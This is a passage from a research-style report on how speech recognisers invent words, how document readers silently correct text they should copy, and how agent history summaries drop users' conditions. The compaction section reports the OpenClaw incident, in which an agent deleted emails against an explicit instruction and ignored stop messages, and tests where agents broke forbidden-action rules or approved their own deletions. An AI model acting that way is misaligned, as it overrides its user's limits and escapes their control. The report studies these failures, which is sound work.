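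The results of de Oliveira and colleagues fit this account. QuartzNet, a small and older recogniser, became more accurate with all five enhancers, and wav2vec 2.0 improved with four of them. Whisper large-v3 Turbo and NVIDIA's Parakeet, which were trained on large amounts of noisy speech, became less accurate with every enhancer. Human listeners, who had not been trained on any such dataset, also did worse with every enhancer.

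### When enhancement helps

Familiar noise makes a large difference. In *Training-Free Intelligibility-Guided Observation Addition for Noisy ASR* (2026), Li, Liu and colleagues trained an enhancer on one collection of noisy speech, then tested it on new recordings from that collection and on real recordings from buses, cafés and streets. They also tried mixing the original recording back in. If *y* is the original and *x* the enhanced version, the recogniser receives

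$$w\,y + (1-w)\,x, \qquad w = \frac{\mathrm{conf}(y)}{\mathrm{conf}(y) + \mathrm{conf}(x)}$$

where conf is the recogniser's own confidence in its transcript of each version. The word error rates were:

| Recordings and recogniser | Original | Enhanced | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar collection, Whisper | 3.12% | 2.34% | 2.24% |
| Familiar collection, wav2vec 2.0 | 11.39% | 8.09% | 7.61% |
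| Real public places, Whisper | 6.48% | 15.75% | 5.86% |
| Real public places, wav2vec 2.0 | 42.24% | 30.91% | 24.03% |

On the familiar collection, enhancement reduced errors even for Whisper. In real public places, it more than doubled Whisper's errors but still helped the weaker wav2vec 2.0. With this enhancer, mixing the original and enhanced audio always produced fewer errors than using either alone. A poorer enhancer raised Whisper's error rate in public places to 29.65%. Mixing brought it back to 6.60%, slightly above the rate for the original audio, which suggests that mixing is more useful for limiting the harm from a poor enhancer than as a reason to add one.

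Mixing preserves evidence that the enhancer would have removed, much like giving a main model both a message and its rewrite. However, the recogniser has to run more than once, which adds delay on a live call.

In *Parallel Time-Band Mixing with Learned Observation-Adding for Robust ASR Front-Ends*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) also mixed the original audio back in, using a mask-based enhancer. On real noisy recordings, this cut the smallest Whisper model's error rate from 35.03% to 26.07%, but the large model's only from 6.69% to 6.24%. The case for enhancement is therefore strongest on phones or hearing devices that only have room for a small recogniser.

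People whose speech differs from most training data might also benefit from speech enhancement, at least until the transcription system is trained on speech like theirs. *Objective and Subjective Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Speech Enhancement for Dysarthric Speech* (2025) tested enhancement on the speech of people with dysarthria, a condition that weakens control of the muscles used in speaking. Enhancement seemed to help Whisper when it had no special training on such speech, but generally brought no further improvement after Whisper was trained on dysarthric recordings.

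A deployer with a strong recogniser should probably leave enhancement off unless tests on its own calls show a benefit. It may not be able to turn off all such processing, though. Chondhekar and colleagues point out that computer and phone operating systems often suppress noise and echo by default, before any application receives the audio.

### Sentences nobody said

Recognisers also add words that nobody said when no enhancer has processed the audio. The best-known evidence comes from *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024), which used early versions of Whisper in spring 2023 to transcribe 13,140 short recordings of interviews, some with people who had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. Of the transcripts, 1.4% contained phrases or sentences that nobody had said. In one recording, a speaker described a boy taking an umbrella, and Whisper added that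 he had killed a number of people.

Koenecke and colleagues judged 38% of the invented passages harmful. Their broad definition covered violence and made-up illnesses, but also "Thank you for watching", which they counted as false authority because it makes the speaker sound like a video presenter. The 1.4% figure is probably too low. They found the inventions by transcribing each recording twice and looking for differences, so they would have missed any that came out the same both times.

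Invented text appeared in 1.7% of the recordings of people with aphasia and 1.2% of the others. Long pauses seem to explain part of the difference. Stretches without speech made up 41% of the average recording from a speaker with aphasia and 15% from other speakers, and they raised the risk of invented text in both groups. A pharmacy caller who stops to find a pill bottle leaves a similar pause.

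By December 2023, OpenAI had updated Whisper, and only 12 of the 187 recordings that had led it to invent text still did so. Koenecke and colleagues also ran the 187 recordings through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI. They found no comparable inventions and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI at the time. But they had selected those recordings because Whisper failed on them, so another company's recogniser might have failed on different ones.

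Later work shows that other recognisers do invent text. *HALAS* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2026) tested seven leading open recognisers on recordings of companies' earnings calls, with people checking 3,611 clips by ear. Depending on the recogniser, between 21.4% and 43.8% of the transcripts contained words that matched nothing in the audio. The rate was 23.8% for Whisper large-v3 and about 34% for both NVIDIA's Parakeet and Canary. The researchers chose clips on which the recognisers disagreed, so these are not everyday rates. But the full collection has 57,390 clips, and even if the recognisers invented nothing in the rest, large-v3 would have invented text in about 1.5% of all clips and Parakeet in about 2.1%.

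Most of the inventions were short and common, such as "thank you", "okay" and "yeah". Barański and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to judge severity, and it rated more than a quarter of each recogniser's inventions as seriously distorting the meaning. Even a short invention could be serious in some contexts. At least six of the seven recognisers produced a stray "yes", which does little harm in the transcript of an earnings call, but a voice assistant that had just asked a patient to confirm a dose might take it as the answer.

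Audio without speech is the hardest test because the correct transcript is empty. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, found that Whisper large-v3 wrote words for 61.9% of clips of a silent room and 97.0% of clips of music. Other studies of the same model report rates from about 40% (*Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, 2026) to 95% (*Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, 2026), depending on the sounds and on what they count as invented text. The newer Chinese recognisers Qwen3-ASR, FunASR and Seed-ASR do better, but still wrote text for 25% to 29% of noise-only files in *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026).

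Few callers send a recogniser pure noise, so these figures greatly overstate the risk in ordinary conversation. Zolkepli also searched large collections of real audio for two obvious signs of invented text, long runs of repeated words and text where a separate detector found no speech. These signs appeared in 0.05% of clips from parliamentary debates, 0.39% from conference calls and 2.94% from meetings with distant microphones. For YouTube clips with heavy background noise, many with no speech in them, the figure was 54.7%. Recording conditions can change the rate a thousandfold, so a single rate for speech recognition means very little.

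Recognisers can be trained to stay silent when nobody is speaking, but this can make them miss real speech. Zolkepli tested a Malay version of Whisper whose training had included audio without speech. It wrote words for only 16.7% of the silent-room clips. However, it recovered just 41.1% of short spoken phrases, compared with 69.8% for large-v3, and returned nothing for 58% of clips in which a speaker repeated the same words, so it could miss a patient who says "fifty, fifty" to make sure.

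Zolkepli got better results by training on both audio that should produce no text and synthetic recordings of the phrases Whisper tends to invent, so the model had to learn when "thank you for watching" was actually spoken. The best version wrote words for 2.4% of the silent-room clips and recovered 82.7% of the spoken phrases. It still wrote words for 47.8% of the real recordings without speech, which were chosen because a recogniser had already failed on them.

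## How often document readers correct what they should copy

Document readers change even legible words, whereas speech recognisers mostly invent words when the recording is poor or nobody is speaking. If a customer uploads a form with an unusual surname, the reader may return a more common spelling, and the main model will then look up the wrong patient. How often this happens depends on the reader and the page. In one test, the worst readers restored the expected spelling of about one altered word in twenty. In another, leading readers failed to preserve more than 80% of the altered words.

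### Recognising characters and generating text

Traditional optical character recognition (OCR) finds the lines of text on a page and identifies the characters by their shapes. It typically errs by confusing characters that look alike, such as "rn" and "m". A vision-language model generates the text token by token, using both the image and the words it has already written. It can handle tables, formulas and handwriting in one step. Its language prior, meaning what it has learned about which words are likely, helps with faint print but can also lead it to replace a clear but unexpected word.

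*OCR in the Foundation Model Era*, a survey by Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), defines OCR as faithful transcription, in which everything in the output must be verifiable from the image and any tidying must follow a convention declared in advance.

*Reading or Guessing?* (Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues, 2026) compared five vision-language models with two traditional systems, Kraken and Tesseract, on old printed books in Ancient Greek and Arabic. Neither type was consistently more accurate. Kraken, which was trained on similar books, was best or joint best, but Tesseract did worse than most of the vision-language models. Only the vision-language models got stuck repeating text or slipped into another alphabet.

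The researchers then rendered pages with altered characters and measured the *character error rate*, which is like word error rate but counts characters. At the heaviest level of alteration, the median rise in this rate was between 10.6 and 42.5 percentage points for the vision-language models and between 2.5 and 6.1 for the traditional systems. The vision-language models may have been restoring real words, or they may just have misread unfamiliar sequences of letters.

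### Scrambled words in FaithC4

A test called FaithC4 separates these two explanations. In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) altered about 5% of the characters in 1,455 pages of web text (500 in English, 500 in Chinese and 455 in Korean). In English, they shuffled the inner letters of some words ("standard" became "sdanartd") or replaced letters with look-alikes or random ones. The pages stayed fully legible, so the correct transcript was exactly what each page showed. Fifteen systems read the pages, with no instructions about spelling mistakes.

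When a system got a scrambled word wrong, Lee and colleagues checked whether it had written the original word instead. The table gives results for seven of the systems on the English pages.

| Reader | Scrambled words read wrongly | Share of those errors that restored the original | Errors on clean pages | Errors on untouched words of scrambled pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesseract | 0.69% | 0% | 0.40% | 0.57% |
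| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.60% | 0% | 0.35% | 0.41% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 3.37% | 23.99% | 0.73% | 2.45% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 3.00% | 27.35% | 0.35% | 2.18% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 3.95% | 31.33% | 0.40% | 2.93% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 10.40% | 46.37% | 1.34% | 7.89% |
| olmOCR-2-7B | 4.81% | 58.63% | 0.42% | 3.76% |

The restoration figures are shares of errors, not of all scrambled words. Qwen3.5-4B misread 3% of the scrambled words and restored the original in 27.35% of those errors, which is about 0.8% of all scrambled words. olmOCR-2-7B, a model built for reading documents, restored about 2.8% of all scrambled words. A typical page had about 44 scrambled words, so olmOCR silently corrected roughly one per page. Tesseract and docTR, the two traditional systems in the test, never restored a word.

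Scrambling also caused errors in words that Lee and colleagues had not scrambled. Qwen3-VL-4B's error rate on those words was 7.3 times its rate on clean pages, the largest rise among the general-purpose models. olmOCR's was about nine times its clean-page rate. On a typical scrambled page, Qwen3-VL-4B made about 16 errors in untouched words and fewer than two in scrambled ones. These are averages, and a few pages on which the model skipped several lines could account for much of the rise. Either way, a deployer can't estimate how many errors a model will introduce by counting the typos in its documents.

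Gemini-3-Flash is also a generative model, yet none of its errors restored the original word, and its error rate on untouched words hardly rose. A generative model therefore does not necessarily correct the text it reads. Gemini-3-Flash and Qwen3.5-4B made errors equally often on clean pages, so a test on those pages alone would have missed the difference between them. Size doesn't seem to explain the difference, since Qwen models with around 30 billion parameters were no more robust to altered text than versions with two billion. Gemini was less robust in Korean, where altered text raised its word error rate by 1.3 to 2.1 points, compared with at most 0.2 in English. Traditional OCR would not solve that problem, because Tesseract's word error rate on clean Korean pages was 40%.

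Instructions help somewhat. When Lee and colleagues told Qwen3-VL-4B to copy everything exactly and correct nothing, scrambling raised its word error rate by 1.07 points. Without that instruction, the increase was 2.04 points. But the instruction also raised its error rate on clean pages from 0.29% to 0.66%.

### Why the model restores some words

Lee and colleagues also looked inside Qwen3-VL-4B, which processes its input in 36 successive layers. They highlighted one word on a page, asked the model to read it, and compared the model's internal states when the word was scrambled and when it was normal. The states were almost identical through the first dozen layers, then diverged and differed most in the last layer. The model did not overlook the scrambled letters, since in some early and late layers it gave a scrambled word about twice as much attention as the normal one.

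Of 409 scrambled words, the model restored 20. Nineteen were in the quarter of cases where the final state had moved least, and none were in the half where it had moved most. All 20 had four to seven letters. A short, lightly shuffled word apparently stays close enough to the original for the model to restore it, while a long one ends up too far away. The model never restored words made of random letters, because there was no familiar word to restore.

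This doesn't quite show why the model rewrites. The model uses its last-layer state to choose the first piece of its answer, so if it is about to write "problem", that state will be much the same whether the page shows "problem" or "prbolem". The similarity may partly result from the decision to rewrite, rather than explain it.

Other models may work differently. Karamolegkou and colleagues checked how much the page image contributed to each piece of text by removing the image and seeing how the model's predictions changed. In Greek, olmOCR relied on the image less when it substituted a whole word than when it confused similar characters, but Qwen3-VL-8B relied on it more. A plausible wrong word therefore doesn't prove that the model ignored the page.

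### Training a reader to copy

FaithC4 pages contain dozens of damaged words, so a model may detect that the spelling is unreliable. CHAOS-Bench, a test introduced in *HunyuanOCR-1.5* (2026), changes one character in only two or three words per page, according to *MonkeyOCRv2* (2026). The best reader in the original comparison preserved only 14.15% of the altered words, and MonkeyOCRv2 did only slightly better. Ordinary documents with an occasional typo look more like CHAOS-Bench pages, so FaithC4 probably understates how often readers correct typos.

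Training can change how often a model corrects text it should copy. In *Improving OCR Faithfulness via Gated and Attenuated On-Policy Distillation*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) had small models transcribe each training page several times. A program scored each attempt on its similarity to the correct transcription and, where the page contained altered words, on how many of them it copied exactly. The training made high-scoring attempts more likely. A second model, which could see the correct transcription, gave extra guidance that faded as the small model improved.

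After training to copy faithfully, Qwen3.5-2B preserved 59.9% of the altered words in CHAOS-Bench, up from 4.0%. Its score on ordinary documents also rose, from 80.1 to 91.2. It still failed to preserve about two in five altered words, even though the test resembled its training.

### Invented names in a Uruguayan archive

Real documents have both odd spellings and poor print. In *When Low CER is Not Enough*, Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026) tested 17 document readers on 175 pages from a microfilm archive of Uruguay's military dictatorship (1973–1985). Researchers use such archives to reconstruct state violence and identify victims.

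Vision-language models generally had the lowest error rates. The best, Qwen 3.6 in its reasoning mode, had a median character error rate of 1.72%, compared with 5.74% for docTR and 11.86% for Tesseract. Bad failures on some pages raised its mean to 11.17%, slightly above docTR's 10.23%.

Gardella and colleagues then read the transcripts and found four kinds of failure. They give examples of each but no counts, so the study doesn't establish how common the errors are.

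Some transcripts were incomplete because the reader skipped part of a page or got stuck repeating itself, often at a long row of dots. Some readers corrected the original spelling, but inconsistently. Qwen 3.6, for example, fixed "avejas" but left "permamentes". Some added text that wasn't on the page, including extra names in lists of names, even where the list was clear. Readers also replaced one person's name with another's, or one country with another, usually where the page was easy to read.

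The models that accepted instructions were told not to correct or invent anything, and to write the Spanish word for "illegible" where they couldn't read the page. On one patch with no recoverable text, most of the models shown still wrote plausible words. Their words differed, which suggests that they were guessing and that comparing two models' output might expose some guesses.

A character error rate reveals a missing paragraph, because hundreds of characters disappear. It barely registers a changed name.

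### One wrong digit

Suppose a prescription form contains 2,000 characters. A reader copies all of it correctly except the dose, where it turns "50 mg" into "80 mg". The character error rate is

$$\frac{1}{2000} = 0.05\%$$

Suppose a document reader gets one character wrong on a 2,000-character page, and that error changes a dose. Its error rate is only 0.05%, which would be an excellent benchmark score. A second reader gets the dose right but makes 20 small spelling errors, such as "patlent" for "patient". Its error rate is 1%, twenty times as high, although the main model could easily understand every word. Similarly, changing "Marta" to "Maria" counts as only one wrong character but may open another patient's record.

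At 1.72%, the lowest median error rate in the Uruguayan study, this form would have about 34 wrong characters. They could be 34 scattered errors or two invented names of 17 characters each.

Gardella and colleagues suggest marking the names, dates and identifiers in each test document and scoring them separately. *Render Before Reading* (2026), which studies turning text into images as a defence against prompt injection, already scores critical words this way. It found that high word accuracy could hide errors in identifiers, airline records and source code.

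Lee and colleagues ran a similar test on 150 real product-compliance documents. The systems had to extract ten-character product codes, and a single wrong character counted as a failure. Small vision-language models working directly from page images had a median score of 68.6%, on a measure that penalises both missed and wrong codes. When a separate document reader transcribed the page first and Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked out the codes, the median was 93.5%. Claude is much stronger than the small models, so better transcription may explain only part of the gap.

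Benchmarks can miss invented text entirely. Li and colleagues describe a fault in developing olmOCR 2 that left blank pages out of the training data. The model then invented text when given a blank page. The developers fixed the fault and retrained the model, but its benchmark scores didn't change.

### Text that nobody can read

If a stain covers part of an identity number, a faithful transcript has to contain a gap. *Seeing is Believing?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced KIE-HVQA to test whether models leave one. The researchers blurred or covered parts of the answer in its 400 test items, which are based on documents such as identity cards, receipts and invoices. A model should copy clear characters, copy and flag those that are partly hidden but recognisable, and leave a space for those that nobody could recognise.

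He and colleagues illustrate the rule with the word "Beautiful", in which the "e" is partly covered and the "ti" is completely hidden. The model should include the "e", flag it as uncertain, and leave out the "ti", even though it is easy to guess. This is too strict for a common word, but the same rule prevents the model from guessing the missing digits of an identity number.

They trained a seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL in two stages. First, the model learned from worked examples, with image descriptions by GPT-4o and reasoning by DeepSeek-R1. Then it produced several answers to each question, and a program rewarded those closest to the correct result. The program scored the clear characters, the damaged characters and the final text separately, so inventing a character to fill a gap lowered the reward.

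The trained model scored an average of 58.05 out of 100, compared with 30.21 for GPT-4o and 35.03 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. With the worked examples alone, it scored 52.20. The separate rewards also improved its score on damaged characters, which was 61.34 under the full scheme and 44.15 when He and colleagues rewarded the model only for clear ones. Its performance on ordinary reading tasks hardly changed.

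The trained model's lead over GPT-4o probably overstates the difference in honesty about damaged text. GPT-4o scored just 22.78 on the clear characters, which it normally reads well, and 36.13 on the damaged ones. The test apparently also measures whether a model sorts characters in the required way, which the trained model had been taught to do. All the models in the comparison are now old.

Later tests still find that models seldom abstain on their own. Zhou, Wu and Chang (2026), in *Beyond Blind Compliance*, wrote 1,600 unanswerable questions about documents and 200 answerable ones. GPT-5 objected to 15.4% of the unanswerable questions without being told to check first and 84.4% when told to, but the instruction also made it reject 9.5% of the answerable ones. Gemini-3.1-Pro rejected 79.5% of the answerable questions under that instruction and 19.5% under a milder one. Only two of the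 eight kinds of unanswerable question involved blurred or hidden text, so these figures don't measure how often models object to illegible forms.

Practice with difficult text is not enough to teach models to abstain. *Hawkeye* (2026) fine-tuned models to read illegible text, which mostly stopped them getting stuck in loops. Excluding the loops, the share of output words that did not belong stayed about the same.

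Document readers have the same difficulty with unfamiliar alphabets, even on a clean page. In *GlotOCR Bench* (2026), Hunyuan-OCR wrote text in the wrong alphabet 68.2% of the time, averaged across writing systems, and never returned an empty page. dots.ocr used the wrong alphabet 38.3% of the time and returned nothing 42.1% of the time, a failure that, like a refusal, is easy to detect.

### When correction is wanted

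Correction helps people search old documents. In the *ICDAR 2026 HIPE-OCRepair Competition on LLM-Assisted OCR Post-Correction for Historical Documents* (2026), language models corrected error-ridden transcripts without seeing the page images and substantially improved them on most of the datasets. The scoring was designed for search, where modernised spelling does little harm. The organisers want stricter tests for uses that depend on the historical form, and they list overcorrection as an unsolved problem.

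Correcting a transcript makes it less faithful to the page when the error was the writer's own rather than the machine's misreading, and a corrector that can't see the page can't reliably tell which it was. When Karamolegkou and colleagues applied the same text-only correction to seven document readers in each language, it significantly improved four in Greek and made six worse in Arabic.

Medical records, legal evidence and identifiers need to be copied exactly, as does any document whose errors are useful information. *OmniHandwritingOCR* (2026) found that models corrected errors in students' handwritten work, so software that marked the transcripts could give credit for answers the students had got wrong. A bank checking an invoice for fraud may likewise need to see a misspelled company name, which a model that corrects errors would hide.

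A cleanup layer should therefore copy literally unless the deployer has a specific reason for corrections. The main model can usually interpret a typo, but it can't recover an unusual spelling that the layer has removed. A deployer that also wants corrected text for searching can store it beside the literal copy.

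## How summaries in agents lose the user's conditions

When compaction replaces an agent's history with a summary, the agent works from the summary alone and can't check it against the original. Summaries usually preserve the task and the progress on it, but they often omit the conditions the user set for how to do it.

### How compaction works

The software around the model first checks how full the context window is. If *H* is the history, ℓ(*H*) its length in tokens and $L_{\max}$ the size of the window, compaction starts when

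$$\ell(H) \ge \alpha L_{\max}$$

where α is a fraction that the deployer can choose. UK AISI's *Compaction*, which documents a testing tool from the British government's AI Security Institute, gives a default of 0.9. Some services use a fixed number instead. AWS's *Compaction*, from Amazon's cloud business, gives a default of 150,000 tokens, and OpenAI's *Compaction* has an example with 200,000.

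A model, often the one doing the task, then receives the history and a request to summarise it. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reproduces two such prompts. Anthropic's is a request for anything that would help the work continue, "including the state, next steps, learnings etc.", and doesn't mention the user's rules. The Pi prompt, which the agent OpenClaw uses, has a separate heading for constraints and preferences.

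Finally, the software discards the history and continues from the summary. In Wang and colleagues' tests, summaries of 100,000-token histories were on average 182 times shorter than the originals. The length of a summary hardly depended on the length of the history. With the Pi prompt, one model wrote about 530 tokens for a 10,000-token history and 630 for a 100,000-token one. A rule in a longer history is therefore one of far more details that could go into a summary of almost the same length.

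### The OpenClaw incident

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked the AI agent OpenClaw to look through an email inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. Yue added, "don't action until I tell you to." The agent started deleting emails anyway. Screenshots that Willison (2026) describes show Yue typing "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW" within about two minutes, while the agent kept running commands. Yue could not stop it by phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it.

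Yue blamed compaction. The same routine had worked for weeks on a small "toy" inbox, but the real inbox was large enough to trigger a summary. In Yue's words, "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction." The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) also attributes this explanation to Yue.

Other details make the cause less certain. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes a later post in which Yue described deleting all the "be proactive" instructions from the agent's files beforehand, then added, "Maybe I missed something." Landymore reports in *Meta's Head of AI Safety Just Made a Mistake* that when Yue asked the agent whether it remembered the instruction, its reply began, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." That reply is weak evidence that the rule had survived, because Yue's question had just reminded the agent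 of it.

The ignored stop messages are harder to explain by compaction, since Yue sent them while the deletions were under way. According to readers cited in Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, OpenClaw has a built-in command triggered by a plain "stop". All of Yue's messages contained other words, which may be why they didn't trigger it.

### Repeating the inbox task

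Wang and colleagues recreated the task to test whether compaction could cause this kind of failure. They gave an inbox of 460 emails, about 157,000 tokens, to an agent based on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. They instructed the agent to suggest deletions but not act until told to. When the history reached 100,000 tokens, the software compacted it with the Pi prompt. A script then sent messages such as "Keep going", none of which approved a deletion.

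The agent made no unauthorised deletions before compaction, but made at least one afterwards in 30 of the 100 sessions. The summary had lost the rule in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those (37%), compared with 2 of the 25 sessions (8%) where the summary kept it. The 100 sessions came from only 20 summaries, each continued with five different messages, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

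One summary also changed the task. The user had asked for suggestions, but the summary left that out and described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails, which makes deletion look like the next step.

When the researchers restated the rule in the first message after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. In one of the 13, the agent wrote its own approval and acted on it. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time.

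### How many rules survive a summary

Wang and colleagues built a broader test, ConPact, released in August 2026. They wrote 15 side constraints, such as "Don't send any messages or emails on my behalf", and inserted them into long histories from tool-using agents, research agents and ordinary chats. GPT-5.4 judged whether each summary still contained the constraint. Its judgments matched a human annotator's on all 50 summaries that both checked.

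On average, 17% of the inserted rules survived. The table shows how much this varied when the rule was in the first user message.

| Compaction method | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the last five turns | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Pi prompt | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
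| GPT-5.4-mini, Pi prompt | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

GPT-5.4-mini did much better than the open model even though its histories, at 220,000 tokens, were more than twice as long. It averaged about 50% across the six results, while summaries by the open models averaged about 9%. The overall figure of 17% therefore depends heavily on which methods the researchers included.

The chat histories may be unusually hard. Wang and colleagues built each one by joining about 128 conversations on similar topics, so a summariser might take a rule from the first conversation to be out of date. But they introduced the rule with "For the rest of this session". Retention was also low on the research histories, which didn't need joining at 100,000 tokens, so the joins are not the only problem.

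The researchers also studied 126 constraints that people had written in real software issues, such as an instruction to ignore certain error messages. No method kept more than 28.6% of them. But losing a constraint often made no difference to what the main model would do. One method kept only 0.8% of these constraints, and the model still chose the compliant option in 80.2% of test questions, compared with 97.6% when the constraint was restated. Many of the constraints probably described what a sensible programmer would do anyway.

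Summaries kept more of the rules when histories were shorter, and the best methods kept about 90% on tool-use histories of 10,000 tokens. Retention also depended on where a rule appeared. With gpt-oss-120b and the Pi prompt at 100,000 tokens, it was 36% for a rule in the first message, 57% for one in the middle and 80% for one in the last message. People tend to set conditions at the start of a job, where retention was lowest.

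Wording had a smaller effect. With the same model and prompt, 24.4% of plainly worded rules survived. Adding "This is an important constraint" raised that to 38.3%, and "For the rest of this session" raised it to 36.3%. Using both was no better, at 37.1%. Repeating a rule also helped, but the benefit levelled off at around 30 repetitions, far more than most users would tolerate.

Explicitly asking the summariser to preserve rules helped more, though not enough. Wang and colleagues added this instruction to Anthropic's prompt and tested it on the chat histories. Retention rose from 1.3% to 24.8% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% for a Qwen model.

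### Why benchmark scores hide the loss

Stronger models lose rules too. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, October 2026) tested four commercial models on long tasks such as reproducing a machine-learning paper or rebuilding a program from scratch. The study varied the point of compaction from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. GPT-5.4 compacted its history about 15 times per run at the lowest setting and twice at the highest.

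Scores for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which both have windows of about a million tokens, barely changed with the timing of compaction. But on the paper-reproduction task, GPT-5.3-Codex, which has a 400,000-token window, scored 0.38 with the earliest compaction and about 0.60 when compaction came at 260,000 tokens or later.

The program-rebuilding task came with three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of these rules and the tenth omitted 1.93, although the models were told to include "constraints, or preferences that should persist". Across all compactions, GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76, and Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51.

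Each summary after the first is based on an earlier summary, so a rule that has disappeared is unlikely to return. Still, the loss slowed after the first summary, which kept about 69% of the rules. If every later summary had kept 69% of what remained, under 3% would have been left after ten, but the measured share was about 36%. A rule that survives the first summary is probably easier for the next one to keep because the text is now short. The pooled average may also exaggerate how fast any one model loses rules, because the models that compact most often, and so dominate the later figures, also lose the most.

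Ordinary benchmarks don't detect this loss because they measure the result, and an agent can recover most of what it needs for the result by rereading the code, notes and test results on disk. The user's conditions, such as not using the internet, exist only in the conversation, so an agent that forgets them can't recover them from its files.

Salle and colleagues also rescored the runs, giving zero to any that broke a rule. The original scores stayed within 0.07 of the average for each task no matter how often the agent compacted. The revised scores fell from 0.03 below average with no compactions to 0.28 below with 32 or more. But longer runs also give an agent more chances to break a rule, and there were only a few violations in each group, so compaction didn't necessarily cause the drop.

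In real coding sessions, summaries omitted users' instructions about how to work and limits on what to change or do far more often than descriptions of features to build. Salle and colleagues extracted 269 constraints that users had stated before a compaction in 44 sessions. The next summary kept 81% of them, a much better result than ConPact's, but the two tests used different summarisers and rules. More than a third of the constraints described features, and summaries omitted only 6.2% of those. They omitted 35.9% of instructions about how to work, such as pausing for review, and 36.8% of limits, such as "don't touch X".

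If a user sets three such limits and each independently has a 36.8% chance of being lost, all three survive a single compaction about 25% of the time. With a second model as the judge, the overall loss was 24.5% instead of 19%, but the contrast between features and the other two kinds was the same.

### From a missing rule to a forbidden action

A lost rule does no harm until the agent faces a situation where the rule applies. Chen (2026) created such situations in *Governance Decay*. In one scenario, a company rule forbids sending email outside the organisation. The agent works through some unrelated tasks, the software compacts the history, and the user asks the agent to email an outside lawyer. A program checks whether the agent's next tool call breaks the rule.

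Chen tested seven models in nine scenarios. None of the models broke a rule that was still in the full history. After one compaction, they broke it in 30% of cases, ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. When they had never been given the rule, they acted against it in 47% of cases. In a larger set of compacted histories, the violation rate was 0% when the rule survived compaction and 38% when it did not.

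Violations rose by 50 percentage points for company-specific rules, such as a spending limit or a ban on outside email, but by only 6 for prohibitions that models learn in training, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. A safety test that covers only the trained prohibitions would therefore miss most of the problem. A user's condition, such as Yue's, resembles a company rule because the model did not learn it in training.

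Whether an agent broke a rule depended more on the model that wrote the summary than on the model that acted on it. In a test limited to company-specific rules, GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 7% of cases when it used its own summary and in 53% when it used one written by DeepSeek. A deployer who saves money by having a cheaper model write the summaries may therefore cause an agent to break rules it would otherwise follow.

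These violation rates depend on how much the software compresses the history. With a 300-word limit, Chen's summaries kept 88% of the rules and the violation rate was 7%. With a 15-word limit, they kept 23% and the rate was 28%. Few deployers would limit a summary to 15 words, but Chen's histories were also much shorter than those of agents that work for hours. Chen also found that people who control material the agent reads can make a summary more likely to omit a rule.

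Salle and colleagues found a much weaker link between omitting a rule and breaking it in their program-rebuilding runs. They checked each rule after each compaction, excluding runs in which the agent had broken a rule before the first compaction. Agents broke 0.6% of the rules that the latest summary had omitted and 0.3% of those it had kept, a difference that could easily be chance. In the real coding sessions, agents broke 7 of 24 omitted constraints that became relevant again and 26 of 137 that the summary had kept, which could also be chance.

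The results are compatible because Chen's tests all end with a request for the forbidden action, while most rules seldom come up in ordinary work. Half of the omitted constraints in the coding sessions never became relevant again. Compaction also can't have caused violations that came before it. Claude Opus 4.6 broke a rule in 12 runs of the main program-rebuilding tasks, and in 10 of them it did so before the first summary, typically within about the first 30 steps of a 1,400-step run.

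### Whether long histories are to blame

A rule could also lose its influence without any summary, because so much text comes after it. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, tested this by having models read eight rules early in a conversation and then continue a software investigation. At the end, the user asked for a detailed report. Mistral Large 3 included a required incident number every time, but it obeyed a ban on bullet points in 73% of reports at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16.

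Three of the four models for which Gamage tracked individual rules showed this contrast between prohibitions and requirements. The fourth, Gemma 4 31B, broke almost no rules at any length. The contrast may arise because each reply containing the incident number adds a reminder to the history, while a reply without bullet points adds no equally obvious reminder. All the rules concerned formatting and the histories reached only about 35,000 tokens, so the figures may not apply to a ban on deleting emails.

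ConPact allows a more direct comparison because Wang and colleagues also tested the full histories without compaction. The table shows the share of compliant responses for tool-use histories of about 100,000 tokens. In the first three rows, the model chose between two options. In the last row, it could write a reply or call a tool, and the test used six of the 15 rules.

| Model and test | No rule | Rule in full history | After compaction | Rule restated after summary |
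|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, two options | 46.1% | 65.1% | 58.5% | 98.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, two options | 44.5% | 45.7% | 59.8% | 99.9% |
| Gemma-4-E4B, two options | 37.9% | 39.3% | 45.8% | 99.4% |
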